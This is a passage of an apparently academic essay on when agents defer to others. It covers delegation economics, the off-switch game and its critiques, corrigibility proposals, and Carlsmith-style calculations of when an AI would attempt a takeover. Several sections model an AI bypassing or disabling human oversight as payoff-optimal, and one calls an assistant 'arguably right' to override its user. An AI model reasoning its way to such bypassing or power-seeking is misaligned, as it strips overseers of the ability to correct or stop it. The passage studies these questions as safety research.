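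*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found more generally that a principal would rather delegate a decision than ask for advice and decide herself, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains that the bias in what an expert reports is an order of magnitude larger than the bias in what the expert would decide. In the fuel example, when the bias b is small, the airline loses about b/3 if it asks for advice but only b² if it delegates, because the captain's vague reports do more harm than his caution would.

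The airline can do better than full delegation by letting the captain load any amount up to a limit. The best limit is 1 − b tonnes, which reduces the average loss to b² − 4b³/3. This limit sometimes leaves the flight with less fuel than the airline would want, but the reduction in overloading outweighs that. The table compares the airline's average losses.

| Captain's bias (b) | Delegate fully | Delegate with a limit | Ask, then decide | Decide without asking |
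|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 |
| 0.27 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.0653 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

With a limit, delegating is better than guessing for any bias below 0.5. This weakens the case that an ignorant agent would give up control altogether. It would do better to hand over the detailed decisions and keep the right to set limits, if it can enforce them.

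Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof give another example in a game designed for a laboratory experiment. A manager can let a better-informed worker choose among three projects. In three equally likely situations they agree on which project is best, and in a fourth the worker wants the one that is worst for the manager. If the chance of agreement is above 70%, the manager does best to leave all three projects open. Between about 52% and 70%, she should rule out the project the worker would choose in the fourth situation. Below about 52%, she should pick the project herself. At 60%, she can expect 60 points from leaving all three open, 70 from ruling one out and 64 from picking the project herself.

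Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who might be overruled has a reason to propose what the principal will accept rather than what the expert's information supports.

Delegation is not always better than advice. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to cases where the principal does not know the expert's bias, and found that she may then do better to keep control and ask for advice. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior official with the opposite bias, whose filtering makes the junior's reports more credible. For some levels of disagreement, this arrangement is better than delegating. The passenger knows roughly what the pilot wants, so her decision is easier than that of an agent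 facing an incumbent with unknown aims.

### The right to decide and effective control

In the fuel example, the captain already has his information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers experts who have to work to get theirs. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little real control over it.

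In their model, a principal and a subordinate investigate several projects that look alike at first. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. At least one project would be very bad for her, so she will not choose blindly. If only the subordinate has learned anything, she approves whatever he proposes. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected gain is

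- E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B if she keeps formal authority
- e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B if she gives it to the subordinate

The difference between them is E × e × (1 − α) × B, so the right to decide is worth something only when both parties are well informed and they disagree. The passenger knows nothing about flying, so her E is 0, and the right to overrule the pilot on how to fly the plane would be worth nothing to her. She would refuse the pilot's seat, but she would not need to refuse this right, because she could approve everything the pilot did.

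Keeping formal authority can even make the principal worse off. A subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so giving him the right to decide makes him work harder. Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, E is 0.2 and e is 0.5. The principal expects to gain 44 if she keeps authority and 40 if she gives it away. She would do better to give it away if that raised the subordinate's chance of finding the answer from 50% to more than 60% and left her own chance unchanged. This incentive is a separate reason for deference, and it applies even when the principal could sometimes make a better decision herself.

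Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should keep authority over the matters she knows best. They also point out that a principal who oversees too many matters can't learn enough about each one, so she ends up approving many proposals that are not in her interest. An agent that kept acquiring the right to make decisions would have the same problem unless its capacity to understand those decisions also grew.

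### Experts who share the same goals

If an expert has exactly the same goals as the person who might defer, only the quality of the expert's beliefs matters. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Deference Done Better* how good those beliefs have to be. They compare full deference to giving someone power of attorney. The person expects to do at least as well on every decision she might face by using the expert's probabilities instead of her own. The utilities are still hers, so there is no conflict of interest.

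Dorst and colleagues proved that a person would hand over every decision in this way exactly when she meets a condition they call Total Trust:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

Here π stands for the person's own probabilities, E_π(X) is her estimate of X, and E(X) is the expert's estimate, whatever it turns out to be. If she trusts the expert and learns only that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should also be at least t. For example, a passenger who trusts the pilot and learns only that he thinks the plane has at least 40 minutes of fuel left should herself estimate at least 40 minutes.

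Someone who fails this condition would keep some decisions for herself. Suppose that when the expert thinks a gamble is worth at least 10, she thinks it is worth only 8, and that the choice is between the gamble and a sure payment just below 10. The expert would take the gamble whenever his estimate was 10 or more, and in those cases she would rather have the payment. The condition is also sufficient, but that is harder to prove.

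Trusting the expert's probabilities for individual events is not enough to justify letting him decide. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible situations, in which a gamble pays 29, −3 and −13. The person gives these situations probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so she expects to lose 0.26 on average. She doesn't know which of three sets of probabilities the expert has, but the gamble has a positive expected payoff under all three. Her beliefs pass a weaker test of trust that covers only the probabilities of events, including conditional probabilities. She would still not let the expert make this choice, because she knows he would take a gamble on which she expects a loss.

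An expert can deserve full deference without being certain of his own expertise. Suppose the passenger thinks a storm is equally likely to be north or south of the route. The pilot is 90% confident that it is north if it is north, and 80% confident that it is south if it is south. His beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both cases, so she would rather use his probabilities than her own for any decision that depends on the storm's location. Dorst and colleagues proved that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

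Total Trust depends only on what a person believes, not on what she wants. Two passengers with the same beliefs would both hand over their decisions, even if one wanted to visit her mother and the other to rob a bank. This kind of deference depends less on goals than a passenger's ordinary reason for staying seated does, because it doesn't require her to want to survive. But it requires an expert who will pursue whatever goal the passenger has, and an incumbent with its own goals will not usually do that.

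The passenger's trust in a real pilot is more limited. Dorst and colleagues note that most deference in real life is local, covering only some questions. People trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The passenger can trust the pilot about how to land without trusting him to choose where she should spend the weekend. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that their result also holds for a limited set of questions. So far they have proved that someone who would hand over every decision on a question must trust the expert's estimates about it, but not that such trust is always enough to justify handing over the decisions.

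Even full trust does not always make it best to hand over control, because a person can listen to the expert and then decide for herself. In the storm example, suppose the passenger would gain 1 from a shortcut to the south if the storm is to the north, and lose 12 if it is to the south. When the storm is to the north, the pilot is 90% confident that it is, so he values the shortcut at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3 and rejects it. If the passenger knows how the pilot's confidence varies with the facts, she can infer from his 90% confidence that the storm is definitely to the north, so she would take the shortcut.

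A person who could hear everything the expert thinks, without delay or effort, would never expect to do worse by making the final decision herself, because she could always copy what the expert would have done. An expert with the same goals also has no reason to mislead her, unlike the captain who wanted more fuel. She would then need another reason to leave the decision to the expert, such as a lack of time. A pilot landing a plane in a crosswind can't explain each movement of the controls quickly enough for someone else to make it.

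## Deferring because the goal itself is uncertain

Dorst and colleagues' expert knows more about the world than the person who defers, but neither of them doubts what that person wants. An agent can also be unsure about its own goal. Suppose an agent wants only to give a person whatever she prefers, but does not fully know her preferences. Even if she knows far less than the agent about everything else, she has information about its goal that it lacks, which gives it a reason to let her stop it.

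The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building AI systems on three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them (as listed by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*). In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, asked whether such a machine would let a person switch it off.

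### The off-switch game

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing her (by disabling its off switch, for example), switch itself off, or tell her what it would like to do and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Being switched off is worth 0, and the robot's payoff always equals hers.

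| Robot's choice | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. The average is 10, so Rob would book if it had to choose between booking and doing nothing. But if Rob asks first, Alice will approve only if she would like the hotel. There is a 60% chance of that, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

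Asking can be better even when Rob is confident. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this result. It assumes a rational person, who allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Let Δ be the expected value of waiting minus that of the robot's best alternative. Then

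Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]} ≥ 0

The proof compares waiting with each alternative. Waiting is better than switching off if the action would help, which accounts for the first term, and better than acting at once if the action would do harm, which accounts for the second. Otherwise, waiting gives the same result as the alternative. The robot's gain over its best alternative is the smaller of the two terms. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action might help and might do harm. For the first hotel the terms are 18 and 8, so waiting gains 8. For the second they are 40.5 and 0.5, so waiting gains only 0.5.

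### Whose preferences the agent serves

The theorem relies on a connection between the person's choice and the robot's own goal. Suppose she would allow the action with a fixed probability p, however good or bad it was. Waiting for her decision would then be worth p times the action's average value, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The robot would therefore have no positive reason to leave the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of switch to a lightning strike.

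For agents with most other goals, a person with an off switch is mainly a hazard. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, usually learns nothing about how to get more of them when someone tries to switch it off. Even an agent that was unsure of its own goal would learn from the person's decision only if it thought she knew something about that goal. So the result applies to agents whose goal refers to someone else's preferences, not to agents with arbitrary goals. The airline passenger doesn't need such a goal to defer, since she leaves the controls to the pilot without caring what he wants.

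This exception is still broader in one respect than the case of Gallow's agent that only wants to deliver milk. Rob has the same reason to ask whether Alice prefers luxury hotels or campsites. But if Alice wanted to take over the hotel industry, Rob would have reason to help her, so an agent can defer to one person and still seek power over everybody else.

How far this limits instrumental convergence depends partly on how common such goals are. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI agent may have many final goals, and that respect for human preferences could be one of them. In that case, we can't infer that it would resist shutdown just because survival would serve one of its other goals. We would need to know all its goals and how much weight it gave each. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but Theorem 1 is about an agent that cares only about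 human preferences, not one that gives them some weight among other goals.

### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. Suppose the agent will learn which of several mutually exclusive possibilities, E, is true. If f stands for any act open to it, then

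Σ P(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller because, as Tarsney also notes, an agent can always ignore what it learns. The agent gains from learning first only if something it might learn would change its choice.

Alice's answer tells Rob whether the hotel is worth booking, and Rob loses nothing by asking. But Good's agent would hear the answer and then make its own decision, whereas Rob lets Alice decide. Both lead to the same choice as long as Alice is always right about her preferences, because Rob would then never want to overrule her.

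The gain also disappears once the robot can learn nothing new from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about its goal only from her decision. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats having something left to learn from the person as a third condition for deference, besides an agent with well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are a good enough guide to the goal.

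### Toddlers and other unreliable judges

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond well to one. In the extreme case where a robot knows exactly what an action is worth, deferring to a person is optimal only if that person never makes a mistake.

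To study less extreme cases, they assume that the person allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

If β is close to 0, she almost always makes the right choice. As β grows, her choices become more like coin tosses. She makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then gives the robot's incentive to wait:

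Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is the benefit of the information in her choice. It is large when the robot is very uncertain and she responds strongly to the action's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it just as often but at random.

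Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly where the balance lies. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

We can apply this to the two hotels by giving Rob normal distributions with the same means as before and the same variance, about 833 for both hotels. When the mean is 10, Rob should ask as long as β is below about 42, the level at which Alice would approve a hotel worth −10 to her about 44% of the time. When the mean is 40, β has to be below about 10, and she would approve such a hotel at most about 28% of the time. Alice therefore has to be a better judge when Rob already favours booking more strongly.

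These formulas depend on a particular model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) called that model's assumptions unrealistic and offered a more general analysis. Benavoli and colleagues objected that the irrational person in that analysis tries to get the worst result for herself, which is no more realistic. In their version, the robot learns from a person's choices, such as her choice between two risottos with different amounts of butter. They too found that if she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

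A person can also look less reliable than she is. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who has to pick one even though she cannot compare them. She may choose differently on another day, and a machine that assumes she always has a preference will treat the change as an error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. Benavoli et al. recommend letting people report that they cannot compare two options.

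In one version of the game, the robot first gets a noisy indication of what a customer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how uncertain the robot remained afterwards and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait, but made it worse at choosing what to propose and therefore less useful. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

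### When Alice's answer might mislead

Neth raises two objections to the claim that uncertainty about preferences guarantees deference. One is that Rob can't be certain of learning what Alice really wants. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself. Suppose that her answer is the opposite of her true preference with probability ε. When the hotel's value is between −10 and 90, asking is worth

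0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2%, this is less than 40, and Rob would do better to book without asking. For the hotel worth between −40 and 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until ε reaches about 31%.

The general formula shows why the two cases differ so much. Let G be the probability that Alice would like an action times its average benefit if she would, and let L be the probability that she would dislike it times its average harm if she would. If Rob would otherwise go ahead, it should ask only if

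ε < L / (G + L)

The highest error rate Rob should tolerate is 8/26 for the first hotel and 0.5/41 for the second. As Rob becomes surer that the action is good, L approaches 0, and so does this limit. So for any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case where Rob bypasses Alice.

Rob is still willing to listen in these cases. At an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and obeying her is worth 39.68. Listening and then choosing is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book even if Alice said no. After a "no", the hotel would still be worth about 2.8 on average, since her refusal is more likely to be a mistake than it would be if Rob had started out undecided. Rob meets every assumption of Good's theorem but would not commit to obeying Alice.

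Rob is arguably right, just as the car is right not to obey the toddler. If its probabilities are sensible, Alice does better on average when it books. Neth accepts that this looks reasonable if Rob started with reasonable beliefs about her preferences. But people proposed the off-switch game because they doubted that anyone could specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial probabilities over those preferences is presumably just as hard. A robot that started with strange probabilities might be confident in a terrible plan and expect any objection to be a mistake. Neth's example, also from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

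The formula suggests that a well-calibrated robot would usually ask before doing something like that. If we add a 1% chance that booking the second hotel would be worth −1,000 to Alice, L rises from 0.5 to about 10.5, and Rob should ask unless the error rate is above about 21%. So the danger comes mainly from robots that greatly underestimate the chance of disaster. Neth's objection shows that the guarantee fails, but it does not show that a robot that estimates risks well would often bypass people when the stakes were high.

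### Agents that would rather not learn

Neth also objects that a rational agent need not value information. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but some philosophers defend rules that give extra weight to the worst cases. An agent following such a rule may give so much weight to the risk of being misled that it prefers to receive no evidence.

Suppose that Rob values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Expected utility theory multiplies by the chance itself. Rob's rule is a simple case of a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed.

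Rob has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to Alice, and doing nothing is worth 0. There is a 20% chance that she will say something encouraging, and if she does, the plan is 90% likely to be good. Rob would then go ahead, because

−10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2

If she said nothing encouraging, Rob would do nothing. So before the conversation Rob faces a 2% chance of −10, an 80% chance of 0 and an 18% chance of 10. It values this gamble at

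−10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.18² × 10 ≈ −0.07

Rob would therefore rather do nothing than hear what Alice thinks, although an expected-utility maximiser would value the conversation at 1.6. But by avoiding the conversation, Rob also drops the plan. An agent that refuses to defer in this way may do less, and will not necessarily take control.

Good's theorem also assumes the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, which means setting its new probability for any claim to its old probability of that claim given the evidence. Neth argues that advanced AI agents would have reason to doubt this about themselves, because the calculation can be too hard for any computer to do exactly in a reasonable time and a physical machine can malfunction. He has shown elsewhere that if an agent gives any nonzero probability to failing to conditionalise, there is some situation in which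 it should refuse free information.

That result does not establish how often such situations arise. Neth replies that anyone who expects deference to be reliable should have to show that these situations are rare. He also thinks that misleading signals are common in real life, which makes his other objection the more practical one.

### A helpful assistant with private information

So far the person has known at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. A person and an AI assistant want the same result, but each sees only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies that gives the best result on average.

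In one of their examples, a user wants help deleting some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The two are equally likely, and only the assistant knows which it wrote. The table gives the payoffs for running the code. Not running it has a payoff of 0.

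| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 expects −1 if she agrees, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues proved that this is the highest average payoff the assistant and user can achieve.

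The assistant bypasses a rational user even though their goals are identical. If it always asked, she would refuse some code that would have worked, because she can't tell it apart from code that would crash her computer. When the assistant runs legacy code without asking, it gets the benefit of 3 on version 1.0, and the code fails harmlessly on version 2.0.

Giving the user a little more information can make the assistant defer less, even though it could always defer without loss if she had all of its information. The assistant would never need to defer if it had all of hers. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

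Garber and colleagues also proved that letting the assistant send messages can reduce deference. In a simple illustration, the assistant has written script A, B or C, the user has one of four systems, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −3 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −3 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

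If the assistant can't tell her which script it has written, it does best to ask every time. She agrees only if she has system 4, and the average payoff is 5. Asking about script C gives a total of 20 across the four systems, while running it without asking would give 18.

Now suppose the assistant can attach one of two labels to its request. The best plan is to use one label for script A and the other for script B, so that she can agree to A on systems 1 and 4 and to B on systems 2 and 4. If the assistant also used one of these labels for script C, she would run C on system 4 but also on system 1 or 2, where C does harm, for a total of 17. The assistant therefore runs C without asking, and the average payoff rises to 6.5. With a third label, the assistant could identify every script and would go back to always asking.

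In all these games the user gains when the assistant bypasses her, because the payoffs represent everything that matters to her. Garber and colleagues warn that real payoff functions may leave out some of what people want, so bypassing them could do harm. Their model also assumes that asking does not itself lower the payoff and that the game has only one round.

### Several agents, and deference without uncertainty

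Agents that would each defer when acting alone may not defer when acting together. Agrawal and colleagues describe a firm with two AI agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The manager knows what the campaigns are worth but sometimes makes mistakes.

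If the second campaign is certain not to run, the first agent prefers asking the manager (expected value 0.49) to launching its campaign at once (0.48). But if the second agent launches without asking, the first prefers to launch too (−0.10) rather than ask (−0.18), because asking would let the manager run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way, so the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without asking. By their own estimates, both would do better if both asked. Agrawal and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, because an agent's reason to ask then doesn't depend on what the other does.

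Other researchers have tried to secure deference by ranking it above everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent that prioritises deference and keeping its off switch available over its task reward. It proves that such an agent allows correction in a single round of the partially observable game, where a merely helpful assistant might not. Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose giving absolute priority to shutdown instructions, so that no amount of success at the task could justify ignoring them.

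The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed another approach, in which designers would give an agent no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. As *The Veto Variable* points out, such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its goal. Both approaches build a special kind of preference into the agent, so they show that a capable agent could leave its off switch alone but give no reason to expect this of agents whose goals nobody designed for that purpose.

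## Weighing the attempt against the alternatives

An agent that doesn't care about people's preferences may still leave them in charge because trying to replace them looks worse than its other options. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) treats seizing power as one option among several. Carlsmith expanded the framework in a 2025 essay, where he also admitted that some of his earlier work had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague.

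Carlsmith starts by arguing that an agent can choose to seize power only if it can make plans, act on them and stick to them, and if it considers seizing power as an option. Someone fetching a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure she gets it, and would reject the plan if she did. The agent must also care about results far enough in the future to have time to gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects companies to build agents like this, because running a science experiment or a business takes most of the same abilities. But an agent that meets these conditions could still have better options than seizing power.

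Carlsmith compares the agent's best plan for seizing power with its best plan that doesn't involve doing so. Besides the chance of success, he considers four things:

- satisfaction, or how good the agent finds the peaceful plan
- ambition, or how much it values what it would have after succeeding
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid trying and failing

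His example is an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of hacking her company's payment system and getting away with about $10 million. If she succeeds, she will have to hide abroad under another name, so her ambition depends on how much she wants $10 million if she has to live that way. Suppose she values life in hiding with the money at 0.8 and prison at 0, and that lying and stealing cost her 0.1 whether or not the police catch her. The attempt is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3, so she should steal only if she values her present life at less than 0.3.

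### The break-even probability

We can write the comparison as a formula. Let W be the value of success, L the value of failure, c the cost of trying and D the value of the best alternative. An agent whose chance of success is p should try if

p × W + (1 − p) × L − c > D

which is the same as

p > (D + c − L) / (W − L)

The right side is the break-even probability. Tarsney's condition for attempting to gain absolute power is the special case where W is 1, L is 0 and trying does not itself reduce the agent's utility.

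Suppose W is 1, L is 0 and c is 0.05. If D is 0.2, the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 25%. If D is 0.9, the chance must be above 95%. If D is 0.96, the agent should not try even if success is certain, because W − c is only 0.95. Gallow's lack of interest in becoming a billionaire may reflect this kind of comparison.

Making failure worse has the most effect on agents with little to lose. If L falls from 0 to −1, the break-even probability rises from 25% to 62.5% for an agent with D = 0.2, but only from 95% to 97.5% for an agent with D = 0.9. Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping what an agent wants and shaping the options it has, and thinks researchers have paid too little attention to combining the two. Societies do both when they teach children that crime is wrong and make it hard to get away with.

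An agent that doesn't try to take power can usually do something better than nothing, such as trade, persuade the incumbent, or wait for better odds. In a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued that even an AI with goals very different from ours would have good lawful alternatives. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a vast number of paperclips. A war would use up resources, turn people and other AIs against it, and perhaps end with people shutting it down. Barnett added that people with different values already live alongside one another with far fewer violent takeovers than a strong version of instrumental convergence would predict.

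Another commenter replied that Neanderthals could have made similar points about modern humans and still went extinct. The example is a fair warning about what can happen to the weaker of two populations. But one population can displace another without any member deciding to take over, so the example provides little evidence about when a single agent would find the attempt worthwhile. Barnett's alternative also leaves part of instrumental convergence intact, because an AI that grows rich by lawful means is still gaining power, even if it chooses not to seize control.

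### When success is nearly certain

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, can skip most of this comparison because they imagine an agent that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. An agent that is almost certain to succeed can ignore what would happen if it failed. An agent with many routes to power can also avoid those that involve anything it dislikes. If it were averse to killing, it could look for a way to take over without killing anyone, or without doing anything that it defined as killing. With p close to 1 and c close to 0, the condition for trying becomes W > D, so the agent needs only some use for the extra power.

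Even that condition can fail. Carlsmith imagines someone who would like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, leaving a wasteland to rule. He also imagines a person who wants to make a single paperclip and to spend the next week with his family. Ruling the world would let him check his paperclip over and over, but taking over would require a month of hacking and construction away from home. He would do better to stay with his family and be slightly less sure about the paperclip.

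A defender of the classic argument could reply that a sufficiently powerful agent could take the kingdom intact, or conquer the world without leaving home. Carlsmith accepts this but points out that it requires assuming even more power. He thinks this assumption may be true, and finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent could take over by itself if AI progress were very fast. But many slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new agent. If the agent needed help from AIs with other goals, it would have to share what they won, which would make success worth less to it.

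How easy it is to succeed also matters for human crime. As Carlsmith notes, you might have some chance of robbing the local drugstore and getting away with it, but saying that you "could" do it leaves out how good that chance is. Similarly, an argument that begins with an agent that "could" take over leaves out how likely the attempt is to succeed.

### Short-term and easily satisfied goals

Some goals make seeking power less attractive, however likely it is to succeed. A superintelligent child might want to eat as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and not care what happens afterwards. Taking over the world's candy factories would be a good long-term plan, but she would run out of time.

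Suppose she can eat one piece a minute from the bowl in front of her, or spend t minutes getting access to a supply that lets her eat k pieces a minute. The second plan gives her k × (10 − t) pieces instead of 10. If getting access takes five minutes, she needs to eat more than twice as fast afterwards to come out ahead. If it takes nine, she needs to eat more than ten times as fast, and if it takes ten, she has no time left to eat. She would still grab her brother's bag if that took only a few seconds and let her eat faster.

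Carlsmith makes the same point about an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task and would have no time to hack into extra computers. A deadline that restrains one agent may not restrain another that can gain and use power more quickly. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short enough to give even a very capable agent little reason to seek large amounts of power, but some are not, such as helping a company grow over five years. An AI could also acquire a longer horizon than its designers intended, for example if it interpreted an instruction to be harmless as covering harm in the distant future.

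An agent can also care about the distant future and gain little from extra resources. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, consider an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, which would end up with nothing if it failed. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it. Thornley and MacAskill recommend that developers try to train AIs to value wealth differently. In their main example, the utility of having w dollars is

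u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This rises quickly at first and then levels off. A wealth of $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth almost exactly 1.

Suppose people offer this second agent $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. The $394 has a utility of just over 0.98, so the offer's expected utility is just over 0.5, which is better than an even chance of ruling the universe. An agent with the same doubts about payment, but whose utility was proportional to its resources, would have to be offered about 98% of the universe to cooperate. Both agents prefer more resources to fewer, but the second agent can get nearly everything it wants without taking over.

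However, no payment is large enough to deter some agents. An offer that the agent trusts at 51% can never be worth more than 0.51, so it will fail if the agent thinks it has a better chance than that of taking over. A modest goal can also discourage a risky bid for the universe but make safer theft more attractive, if utility levels off too soon. If $10 were nearly as good as $394, the agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

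These exceptions depend more on the shape of a goal than on its content. The agent with the levelling-off utility could want paperclips or poetry, as long as the first few dollars' worth mattered far more than the rest. This exception is therefore broader than the case of Gallow's milk-deliverer but narrower than that of the passenger, who would stay in her seat even if she wanted unlimited wealth. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that a similar attitude to resources is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. Nobody knows how many AIs would have this attitude by default. Thornley and MacAskill report that when researchers trained language models to be cautious about small gambles, much, but not all, of the caution carried over to astronomically large ones.

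*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a related proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends giving AIs most of what they want if that is easy to provide, as long as they aren't caught behaving dangerously. An AI might want a high score for its work, which its developers could simply award. Suppose they give it 99% of what it wants and it is 90% sure they will continue. If it had no other unintended goals, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

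Redwood Research warns that giving an AI the cheap things it wants could backfire if it also had more ambitious goals. Suppose that cheap things make up 90% of what it wants and the other 10% requires power. Once it has the cheap things, it can put all its effort into gaining power. But it also has more to lose. If takeover would give it everything and failure would leave it with nothing, an attempt is worthwhile only with at least a 90% chance of success. If its developers had given it only half the cheap things, 45% would have been enough. So the policy makes the AI less likely to attempt a takeover that could easily fail, but doesn't deter one that is almost certain to succeed.

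### The last small risk of failure

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that even a nearly satisfied agent has something to gain. Yudkowsky's button-presser, which has a 0.999 chance of keeping its button down, could raise that chance by using another star. If every goal leaves some small risk of failure, perhaps every agent has a reason to seek the power to remove that risk.

To see how strong this reason is, we can rearrange the condition for trying:

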